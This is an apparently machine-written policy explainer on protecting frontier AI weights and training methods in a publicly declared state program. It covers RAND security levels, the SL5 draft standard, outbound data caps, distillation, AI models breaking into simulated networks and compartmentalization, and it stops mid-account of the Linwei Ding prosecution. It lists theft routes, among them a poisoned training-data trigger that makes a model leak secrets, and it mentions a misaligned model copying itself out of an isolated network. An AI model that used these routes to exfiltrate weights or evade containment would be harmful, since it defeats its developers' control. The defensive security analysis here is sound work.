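# Securing model weights and algorithmic secrets in a publicly declared state AI program

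## What a state AI program might hide, and what a pledge would rule out

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence of its day. In a state-backed frontier program, a government runs, funds or directs the development of such AI, including work that private companies do on its behalf. Such a program produces things that rival states would like to steal, and news of it may frighten those rivals, so people who write on AI policy disagree about how much of it a state should make public. Some want the state to classify the whole program from the start. Others think the state can announce the program and still secure anything worth stealing.

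Suppose a government announces that it will build a frontier AI system, and names the ministry in charge, the purpose and a rough budget. The program's security officials then have to decide which facts must stay secret. They quickly agree on the trained system itself and the engineers' unpublished methods. They disagree about the data center's location and computing power, the results of safety tests, and the name of the person who can order a halt. One official thinks the announcement was a mistake, because every foreign intelligence service now knows where to start looking. Another answers that a thief needs the files, and that the ministry can guard them just as well after the announcement as before it.

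### What there is to steal

Training a modern AI system means feeding a neural network enormous quantities of text, images or other data and gradually adjusting the numbers inside the network until its outputs improve. The final numbers are the model weights. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files and has suitable chips can run the model without having paid to train it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the US government might run a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas, and warns that thieves could take the weights of a model that the developer uses only internally. Hastings-Woodhouse also cites a finding by RAND, a US research organization, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop motivated states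 from stealing weights. RAND grades the protection of weights from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how that make AI training or use more effective, such as how to choose and order the training data, or which promising ideas failed and why. RAND calls them algorithmic insights. Some of this knowledge is in code and internal documents, and some is only in the heads of the staff. Stealing weights gives a rival one finished model, whereas stolen methods may help it build its own next model if it has the chips and engineers to use them.

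Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to notify the government of plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Rivals want to know how much compute a program uses because it helps them estimate how strong the resulting model will be. This is a fact about the program rather than a file they could steal, and it is hard to conceal completely because training requires buildings, chips and electricity.

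Algorithmic secrets make the hint imperfect. If engineers discover how to reach the same performance with half the operations, their data center can do what previously took two, without any new chips. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for raw computation adjusted for how efficiently the methods use it. By 2025, frontier companies had included this measure in their safety rules. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI committed to run its evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A foreign analyst who counts chips can work out the raw computation but has to guess how efficiently the program uses it.

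Classification is the legal system by which a state restricts information to people it has cleared and punishes disclosure. It differs from physical and computer security, though officials normally use them together. A company can encrypt its weights and post guards without classifying anything, and an agency can leave a classified document on a badly protected server. Besides technical assets, officials can classify a budget line, a safety report, a legal opinion, or even the fact that a program exists.

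### Three meanings of "secret program"

Many people take the phrase "secret AI program" to mean that last possibility, a hidden program, whose existence the state conceals. The Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs, was hidden in this sense during the Second World War. The public and most of Congress did not know of it. A declared program is the opposite. Its existence and general purpose are public, though other things about it may be secret. The United States already makes a similar distinction for its most closely guarded work, where a special access program may be acknowledged or unacknowledged.

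A state can publicly declare an AI program and still prevent outsiders from obtaining its weights, reading its methods or seeing what it does from day to day. The US military's use of commercial AI works roughly like this. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the Department of War announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks. The public knows about the agreements but cannot see what happens on those networks. This example concerns the use of AI more than its development, but the same arrangement could cover a laboratory that trains models.

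A state AI program can also keep secret its rules on what it may do, who can stop it, who audits it and what happens when something goes wrong.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a public document on AI in national security, President Trump ordered officials in June 2026 to issue a classified annex within 90 days "to address sensitive national security issues." Citizens can read the main text, including its ban on using AI for unlawful surveillance, but not what the annex adds or whether it makes exceptions. The memorandum also calls for a roadmap to new AI computing facilities with high security requirements, so it covers both secret contents and partly secret rules.

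A state AI program can make its rules public while keeping its weights and methods secret. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or block a US government project's key decisions, such as training a new model. Staff would have a formal channel for dissent, and internal auditors would examine how the project manages risk. Congress could create all of this in a public statute.

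When people confuse these meanings of secrecy, they end up arguing about different things. A critic may complain that an AI program is secret because nobody outside it knows who can shut it down. If an official replies that the government announced the program last year, the official is answering a different complaint, that the program's existence was hidden.

### What a non-secrecy pledge would promise

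A non-secrecy pledge would be a state's public promise not to hide the existence of any frontier AI program it runs. The state would have to declare each program and its general purpose, but could still withhold the weights and methods. Read literally, the pledge would also let the state keep its rules for the program secret, so it could honor the pledge and still tell its citizens very little about who controls the system.

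The pledge would have to define which programs count as frontier. A compute threshold like the 10^26 figure is the obvious candidate, but better methods let a developer get more from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss capable systems. Private companies are another difficulty, because rivals may regard a company's work as the state's even where the government has little to do with it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes research showing that Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from the company DeepMind, by treating the abilities of private firms as an extension of state power. A pledge that covered only government laboratories would do little to reassure such observers. Timing also matters, since a state that declares a program only after training has finished has hidden it during the most important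 months.

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have given such a pledge, and no named author appears to have proposed one as a promise that a state makes on its own, though an obscure policy paper may contain one. The nearest published idea is an agreement between states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that "early agreements to avoid secrecy" may be critical both to a scheme in which states deter each other from dangerous AI development by threatening sabotage and to one that would let them halt development altogether. Without such agreements, the paper argues, countries may be unable to trust each other not to run undetectable projects. It suggests that tracking the location of all AI chips could make a secret data center much less likely. It also groups secret development with development in hardened facilities (sites built to withstand attack) and raises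 the question of whether agreements could provide confidence that neither is happening. A non-secrecy pledge is narrower, because it would leave a state free to harden whatever it had declared.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China first set up bilateral disclosure mechanisms, which other countries could join using standard reporting formats, and then move from voluntary transparency to binding commitments and verified limits. In both papers, a state that discloses information can expect something in return from the other side. A state that pledged alone would have no such assurance, but it could act without waiting for a negotiation to succeed.

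A state that pledges not to hide an AI program must also get others to believe it. Patell and Guest study a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations, but their account of credibility also applies here. A commitment is credible when adversaries believe that the state will uphold it. A state can make its commitment more credible by "tying hands", which means making it more damaging to break its word later, typically by promising in public so that audiences at home and abroad can punish a breach. They see two weaknesses in this approach. Once AI has shifted the balance of power, the gains from cheating may outweigh the damage to the state's reputation. Leaders also change, or change their minds, so a rival may learn little from an honest promise by today's government about what the next one will do. A non-secrecy pledge has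 a further weakness, because audiences can punish a hidden program only if they find out about it.

The pledge would also make it harder to protect the program through concealment. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller describes three ways a state can avert an attack on its AGI development. It can make attacks look unlikely to succeed, for instance by hardening its infrastructure or concealing its facilities; it can threaten retaliation; or it can reassure rivals, for instance through transparency. Information that reassures rivals can undo concealment. The severity of this transparency-security trade-off depends on what the state discloses, since a government can acknowledge a program without revealing the location of every facility.

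### Why governments face the question now

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI. The wording quoted in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark 2024) does not specify how secret the program would be. The name suggests a hidden program, but the Commission proposed it in a public report. Tegmark objected to the race itself, which he called a "suicide race," and his objection would apply equally to a declared program and a hidden one. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright made the same comparison in February 2025, when he described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2."

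On October 4, 2026, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its announced job is to coordinate the federal effort on AI. That description does not include building models, so the Force is not itself a frontier program, hidden or declared.

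The Force could still shape how much outsiders learn about frontier development. It adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it would commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability." Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the Force, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. Whether this oversight is open or closed depends on whether officials publish those warnings.

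So far the arrangement is voluntary. The companies signed a nonbinding accord with the White House in September, and the Force's first meeting produced no new laws or rules. On December 3 its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories and reports that they have until the end of December to hire external safety auditors. The auditors would add outside scrutiny of private developers, but the companies' promise to accept them does not commit the state to declaring its own programs.

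On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails. First, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about the risks. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement does not mention secret state programs. If "developers" means only companies, a state could sign the Compact and still keep a hidden program. Applying the second guardrail to governments as well would move the Compact some way toward a non-secrecy pledge.

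## How model weights are stolen and protected

The weights of a state AI program, whether declared or secret, are files on machines that its staff use every day. Sealing the files in a vault would prevent anyone from using the model. They move from the machines that train the model to storage, and from there to the machines that run it, and a thief needs only one weak point along that path.

### From the training cluster to the user

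During training, thousands of specialized chips called AI accelerators each hold part of the model and exchange updates over fast cables. The system periodically saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the current weights, so that a hardware fault does not waste weeks of work. A checkpoint from late in training is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

After training, the number of copies of a model's weights grows. Researchers load the model to test it, study its inner workings or fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Other employees use it in their daily work. To serve the public, the developer puts copies in several data centers and connects them to the internet through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests and receive answers. Some customers run a model on their own premises, where the developer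 has to rely on the customer's security. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the study that introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale, treats training, research, internal use, the public API and customers' premises as five separate environments to protect. Because a thief needs only one copy, poor security in one environment can undo the protection of the others.

Encryption protects we​​ight files on disk and on the network, but chips normally have to decrypt the weights to compute with them. An attacker who controls the host computer may then be able to read the weights from memory. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this by using hardware to keep the decrypted data in a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly favored it as the next step, though in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production use.

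Model weights attract thieves because they contain the results of expensive training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but it contains much less information and an engineer can memorize it.

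RAND counts one, or perhaps two, cases in which a developer permanently lost control of a frontier model, citing the leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both leaks seem to have started with people outside the company who had legitimately received a copy. Other known incidents were less serious. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology, and in April 2026 an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. Neither account describes a theft of weights. The group could use Mythos Preview, which is serious, but using a model does not give someone a copy of its weights.

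The short list is weak evidence that such thefts are rare. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew about had never become public. A state that stole a model's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories. It included a method if it found evidence of real-world use or if the experts vouched for it. Many of the methods are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others rely on bribery, extortion, or planting a spy as a job candidate. Attackers can also tamper with equipment before the developer receives it, or pick up the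 faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off. The list also includes an armed break-in and a military takeover. Some of the tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

These routes are largely independent, so a strong defense against one does little to make up for weakness against another. Even an excellent firewall will not help a company if a new acquaintance offers to pay off an engineer's gambling debts in exchange for access.

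RAND sorts attackers by resources and skill into five operational capacity (OC) classes, OC1 to OC5, and defines each security level by the class it should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should thwart | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try everyone at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
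| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; protection equal to that for Top Secret material; eight layers |

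The experts mostly agreed about the lower security levels but not the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others said no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

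Companies say little about which security level they have reached, so the public estimates are mostly outsiders' guesses. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on developers' safety claims, OpenAI is probably slightly above SL2, and Google DeepMind's statement that it has implemented SL2 is believable. The commentary finds xAI's claim that it could keep its critical model information from a motivated non-state thief very implausible. These guesses seem to predate OpenAI's most capable models of late 2026, so the companies may have improved since. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5, and on the present path the industry will probably automate AI research before reaching that level.

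If the SL2 estimate is roughly right, that level is a poor starting point for a state program. RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, and a government that builds frontier AI should expect foreign intelligence services to be interested from the first day.

### What the SL5 Standard requires

The SL5 Task Force has made the most detailed public attempt to describe the top security level, SL5. The nonprofit, founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from frontier AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of anything publicly known.

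The draft first requires developers to train their most sensitive models, and use them internally, on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. Within it, small isolated sections called Weight Enclaves contain the weights and the few machines that need direct access to them. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there. Researchers can still experiment freely on the wider internal network, which matters because the draft is meant for a company where AI does much of the research. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility. Traffic between sites on the wider network must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

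Accelerators must keep the weights safe even if an attacker controls the host computer. They have to block the host from reading their memory, encrypt everything they send to other chips, resist physical tampering and prove to other machines that they are running approved code. Current products do not meet all these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, memory isolation depends partly on the host's main processor, and makers of commercial chips generally do not promise that their products will resist physical attack. Developers need to approach chipmakers early, because nobody can add these features once the design is final.

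The draft sorts staff into five tiers of trust. Everyone fills in a background form modeled on the US security clearance form. People in the higher tiers also sit for interviews and accept closer monitoring, limits on outside work and restrictions after they leave. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights. Only members of the top tier may enter the secure rooms without an escort, but even they may not enter alone.

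The rooms follow the US intelligence community's rules for places where people handle its most sensitive information. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, interlocking doors that admit one person at a time, and shielding against stray radio signals. The racks inside the enclaves need extra shielding. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

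The draft by Thiergart and colleagues covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and chip design, and leaves most everyday controls to later versions. It does not yet include a way to stop a misaligned AI model (one with aims its developers did not intend) from copying itself out of the network. Data coming into the network may contain hidden attacks on the AI, and no known method reliably detects them. The researchers also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They do not know whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand a state attacker. If not, sites may have to exchange large files on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several distant data centers.

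According to MATS, a research training program, the SL5 team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to develop the missing security measures for hardware, software, staffing and buildings, so that the United States could reach SL5 if it decided it needed to.

The draft assumes a developer that doesn't need outside users, at least for its most sensitive models. The public cannot reach anything on the SL5 network. A company that sells access to its best model would have to store a copy somewhere less secure or stop selling access. A state program with no customers could adopt the whole design more easily.

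### Limiting how fast data can leave

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues require hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave a Weight Enclave. The cap slows the theft of weights, which are very large files, but leaves enough capacity for the model's useful outputs, such as answers, test results and research plans, which are usually small. It works even when the other measures have failed, because a hacker who has taken over every computer inside still cannot send data any faster than the hardware allows.

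Take a model with 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and suppose each one takes up one byte. The file is 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes. If the cap is 100 kilobytes a second, then

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 20,000,000 seconds,

which is about 231 days. The thief would also have to use the entire connection for all that time, which would leave no room for legitimate traffic and would be hard to miss. At 10 megabytes a second, the same theft would take a little over two days.

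A thief can shorten the wait to about 116 days by storing each parameter in half a byte, with some loss of quality. If four enclaves each have a copy and the thief has broken into all of them, each can leak a different quarter of the file, which cuts the time to about a month. The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, since 2 terabytes fit on a device smaller than a matchbox. The draft therefore combines the cap with guards, escorts and encryption.

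RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limits of this kind. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hamper legitimate work. Which side is right probably depends on what the model is for. A token of English text is roughly four bytes, so 100 kilobytes a second carries about 25,000 tokens a second, enough for 500 AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second. That might be enough for an internal research program, but it is far too little for a public service with hundreds of millions of users. The draft suggests ways to save capacity, such as removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. It leaves each developer to set the cap according to the size of its model and the attackers it fears.

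### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without access to the weights. In distillation, someone sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. An outsider who distills someone else's model gets different weights and usually a weaker model, but may save a great deal of research and money. The copy tends to be best at the kinds of tasks the questions covered. RAND lists distillation among its 38 attack vectors, alongside model extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out the weights from the model's responses.

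An outbound data cap does little to stop someone from copying a model through its answers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each total about 4 gigabytes, which could leave the enclave in about 11 hours at 100 kilobytes a second. Defenders also have to monitor who is asking and what they ask. RAND's measures include limiting how many requests one account can make and looking for suspicious patterns. But a determined copier can open many accounts and make each look like an ordinary customer.

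In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. In 2026, US developers accused Chinese competitors of doing the same on a large scale. Such accusations are hard to settle from the outside. Heavy use of an API may be ordinary business, and a new model can resemble an older one because its developers trained it on web pages containing the older model's answers.

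For a state program, the risk depends mainly on who can use the model. Outsiders can query a model that the government offers to businesses or the public, however well it guards the original files, but they cannot query one kept on an isolated network for government staff.

### Attackers with AI models of their own

RAND's classes are based on the assumption that skilled attackers are scarce. An OC5 operation is dangerous because it requires a team that only a few states can assemble. That assumption looked weaker by the end of 2026.

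The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated computer networks and measures whether an AI can break into them on its own. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on December 1, describes a much harder test. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its designers did not plant a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time.

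*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which AI models started on a networked machine without login credentials and had to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the network's research section. The article reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

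The test was easier than a real theft in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. The network ran automated protection, but no security team was watching it or responding. One Windows defense for stored passwords was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they effectively started with an attacker's foothold already in place, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The task also didn't include finding a multi-terabyte file and getting it out unnoticed.

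Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another evaluation of one of the two models, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." The model also succeeded only about half the time on tasks that tested whether it could avoid detection. The two evaluations may well be compatible, since a network that nobody is watching is not fully hardened against a thief who needs months to remove a file. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. Under OpenAI's rules, one way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

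The low price of AI security research is the most worrying figure for anyone guarding weights. If a few hundred dollars can buy days of original research from a model, a criminal group can attempt attacks that once required a state's hacking unit, and a state can run many more attempts at once. Safeguards and user checks limit what customers can do with the public versions of these models, but a thief who stole the weights could run the model without them and use it to help with the next theft. Defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws, but they have to fix them before someone else gets in.

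Skill at hacking does not let an AI directly defeat an air gap or a cap on outbound data. An AI that is very good at attacking Windows servers still needs a way into the network and a fast enough connection to get the weights out. AI hackers therefore strengthen the case for physical limits over software-only defenses.

### Which protections depend on secrecy

The official in the opening example who regretted the announcement thought it had shown foreign spies where to look. Whether that matters depends on how well the program is protected.

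Isolation, outbound caps and encryption work equally well whether or not a program is publicly known. At a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, 2 terabytes take 231 days to leave, regardless of who knows about the project. Encryption follows the old rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Attackers may start sooner and try harder against a declared program, so these measures will face more attempts.

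Staff are the most exposed part of a declared program because once a government names the ministry in charge, foreign recruiters know whose employees to approach. Vetting, monitoring and the rule that nobody handles the weights alone still work when a person's employer is publicly known, but they have to guard against more recruitment attempts. A hidden program would attract fewer of these attempts while it stayed hidden.

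Publicity makes buildings and equipment easier to attack only if it reveals sites or suppliers, which a declaration need not do. An attacker who knows a site's address can park nearby with an antenna or study the guards' routine, and one who knows a supplier can try to tamper with a shipment. Shielding, guards and inspections are meant to stop these attacks.

Thiergart and colleagues do not ask developers to conceal their sites or the existence of their programs. Their discussion of site selection covers fences, access controls and the layers of security around the secure rooms. This omission is only weak evidence that concealment is unnecessary, because the draft is incomplete and later versions will build on US military rules for classified computing, which may add restrictions. RAND does recommend that, from SL4 upward, developers treat sensitive details of their weight security systems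 as restricted information. A declared program could follow that advice by keeping secret its alarm layouts, its exact limit on outbound data and the names of the people who hold the keys.

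## How algorithmic secrets leak and are protected

A cap on outbound data can delay the theft of a model's weights for months, but it barely slows the theft of a method. A page of text describing a new training technique is about 2 kilobytes, which takes a fiftieth of a second to send at 100 kilobytes a second. An engineer who understands the technique can also explain it to someone in person, without using the network.

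### Why a method is harder to guard than a file

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on model weights to algorithmic secrets. The same secret usually exists in several forms, so a thief can copy the code, steal a design document or persuade someone to describe it. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but the people who work with a method need it on their own computers, in their meetings and in their messages.

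The size of a secret also affects how easily it can be stolen. A custom training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is awkward to steal, while a tuning trick may fit in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call if Google had not published it in 2017. Even a failed experiment can be worth stealing, because a rival who hears about it can avoid repeating it.

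Outsiders can sometimes infer part of a deployed model's architecture from its speed, answers and test scores, though a subtle training trick may not be detectable this way. Anyone who steals the weights may also learn something about the methods used to produce them.

The gain from a stolen method can last through many models. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had learned the technique before its inventors described it could have made all its later models easier to use. A thief without the chips or engineers to exploit a method can still sell it to someone who has them.

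### The 44 routes

The study draws on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and another ten contributed separately. They judged whether each attack was feasible for each of RAND's five attacker classes, OC1 to OC5, and whether a defender could counter it. The researchers turned these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores, compared the scores for attack and defense, and adjusted the security levels where the scores did not match. They also interviewed eight experts at greater length.

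The panel had strong expertise in security and espionage but included only one specialist in AI research and one in AI safety. Its judgments about how spies work therefore deserve more weight than its judgments about how much secrecy is possible without harming research.

The final list has 44 attack methods, 38 of which come from the study of weights. One of the six additions concerns former employees, and another is elicitation, which means drawing out information in a seemingly innocent conversation. Three more involve watching or listening from outside the building, through devices hidden inside it, or over someone's shoulder. In the sixth, an attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets in response to a particular trigger.

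The experts rated human routes highly feasible for every class of attacker, even OC1, an amateur with a few days and a budget of up to $1,000. These attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. An attacker can question a researcher at a conference reception, or hire someone who has just left the program, without a hacking team. Researchers are promising targets because their profession rewards openness and they may not know which technical details their employer considers secret. The experts gave similar ratings to exploiting exposed passwords or badly configured systems and to tampering with open-source software.

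Looking over someone's shoulder is an effective way to steal information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 at 46 companies in eight countries, in which white-hat hackers captured sensitive information by sight in 91 percent of their attempts. About half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. A guarded laboratory would presumably be harder to spy on than an ordinary office, but its researchers also work in hotels, airports and conference halls unless the rules forbid it.

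AI tools can also leak secrets. A coding assistant that can search a company's whole codebase may show one team's method to an employee on another team. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in one such assistant, GitHub's Copilot Chat, that let attackers extract code and passwords from private repositories. In a program where AI agents do much of the research, an agent could read more secrets in a day than any employee is allowed to see, so need-to-know rules would have to cover agents too.

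### Five levels of protection

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are meant to stop the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. Each level builds on the one below it and on the matching protections for weights. An organization may still choose different levels for its weights and its algorithmic secrets, for instance if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

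| Level | Examples of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Test models off the public internet; software that watches for intruders | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need to know; encrypted devices; exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords; no personal devices or USB drives; background checks; software that flags unusual behavior | Noticeable |
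| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people to open the most sensitive material; soundproof rooms; review of publications and foreign trips | Severe |
| ISL5 | Isolated, shielded buildings; government-cleared staff; no remote work; nobody in two top compartments at once; possibly housing on site | Severe, with no exceptions in an emergency |

From ISL2 upward, the main defense is compartmentalization, which limits each person to the information their work needs. At ISL2 this depends on managers' judgment. At ISL3 computers enforce it, and at ISL4 encryption does too, so that even someone who controls one compartment's servers cannot read another's files.

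ISL4 also includes canary traps. The program gives each team a slightly different version of a secret document, perhaps with one altered setting in a training recipe, and watches for those versions elsewhere. If one appears, security officers know which team's copy leaked. The method works better for documents than for ideas, because a spy who passes on only the general approach may leave out the altered detail.

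The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, the need for compartments and the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding. Some specialists in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most experts from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. They also disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth the lost productivity, though advocates of strict security mostly accepted that the loss would be large, and skeptics mostly accepted that the threat was real. Security researchers can't settle that disagreement without knowing what the secrets are.

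### One training recipe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one hypothetical secret through every level. A company has a training recipe, a combination of techniques and settings that lets it reach a given level of ability with much less compute than its competitors. The training team knows the recipe and keeps it in its own repository, along with the analysis that produced it. Dr. Chen, who works on a separate team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix.

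Without compartments, an employee can paste the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and any of them can download it to a laptop. A thief can then get the recipe by breaking into any one of their accounts, and the company would have no way to tell how many copies exist.

At ISL3, the training team's compartment has the codeword ALPINE and Chen's has the codeword SUMMIT. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that answers Chen's question without describing the techniques, so she never sees the recipe, and a hacker who takes over all of SUMMIT's computers gets only the summary. The owner of the ALPINE compartment approves the transfer. The monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert, because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. ISL3 also limits screenshots, copying to the clipboard and USB drives, which makes it harder for ALPINE's own staff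 to take a copy of the recipe home.

At ISL5, the two teams work in separate shielded buildings, and Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. She sends her question through administrators who are not allowed to read technical material. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it on a storage drive to a handoff point. Someone wipes the drive afterwards. A foreign intelligence service would have to recruit an ALPINE employee or get into the ALPINE building, and would learn nothing about any other compartment by doing so.

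Even at ISL5, ALPINE's staff have the recipe in their heads. The company can limit how many people know it, and vet and monitor those who do, but anyone who resigns takes the knowledge with them.

The arrangement also slows research. Chen gets one answer and may realize the next morning that she asked the wrong question. Data and training methods affect each other, so the two teams would normally test many combinations together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the ISL5 rule against working in two top compartments is particularly hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. A state program that applied the rule everywhere might protect its methods from rivals but still fall behind them. It would make more sense to save ISL5 for a few methods that are both very valuable and separable from the rest of the work.

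### What prosecutors have caught

The best-documented American prosecution over AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Ding joined Google in 2019 and, according to prosecutors, began stealing files in 2022, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models, and some were chip blueprints. According to the original indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

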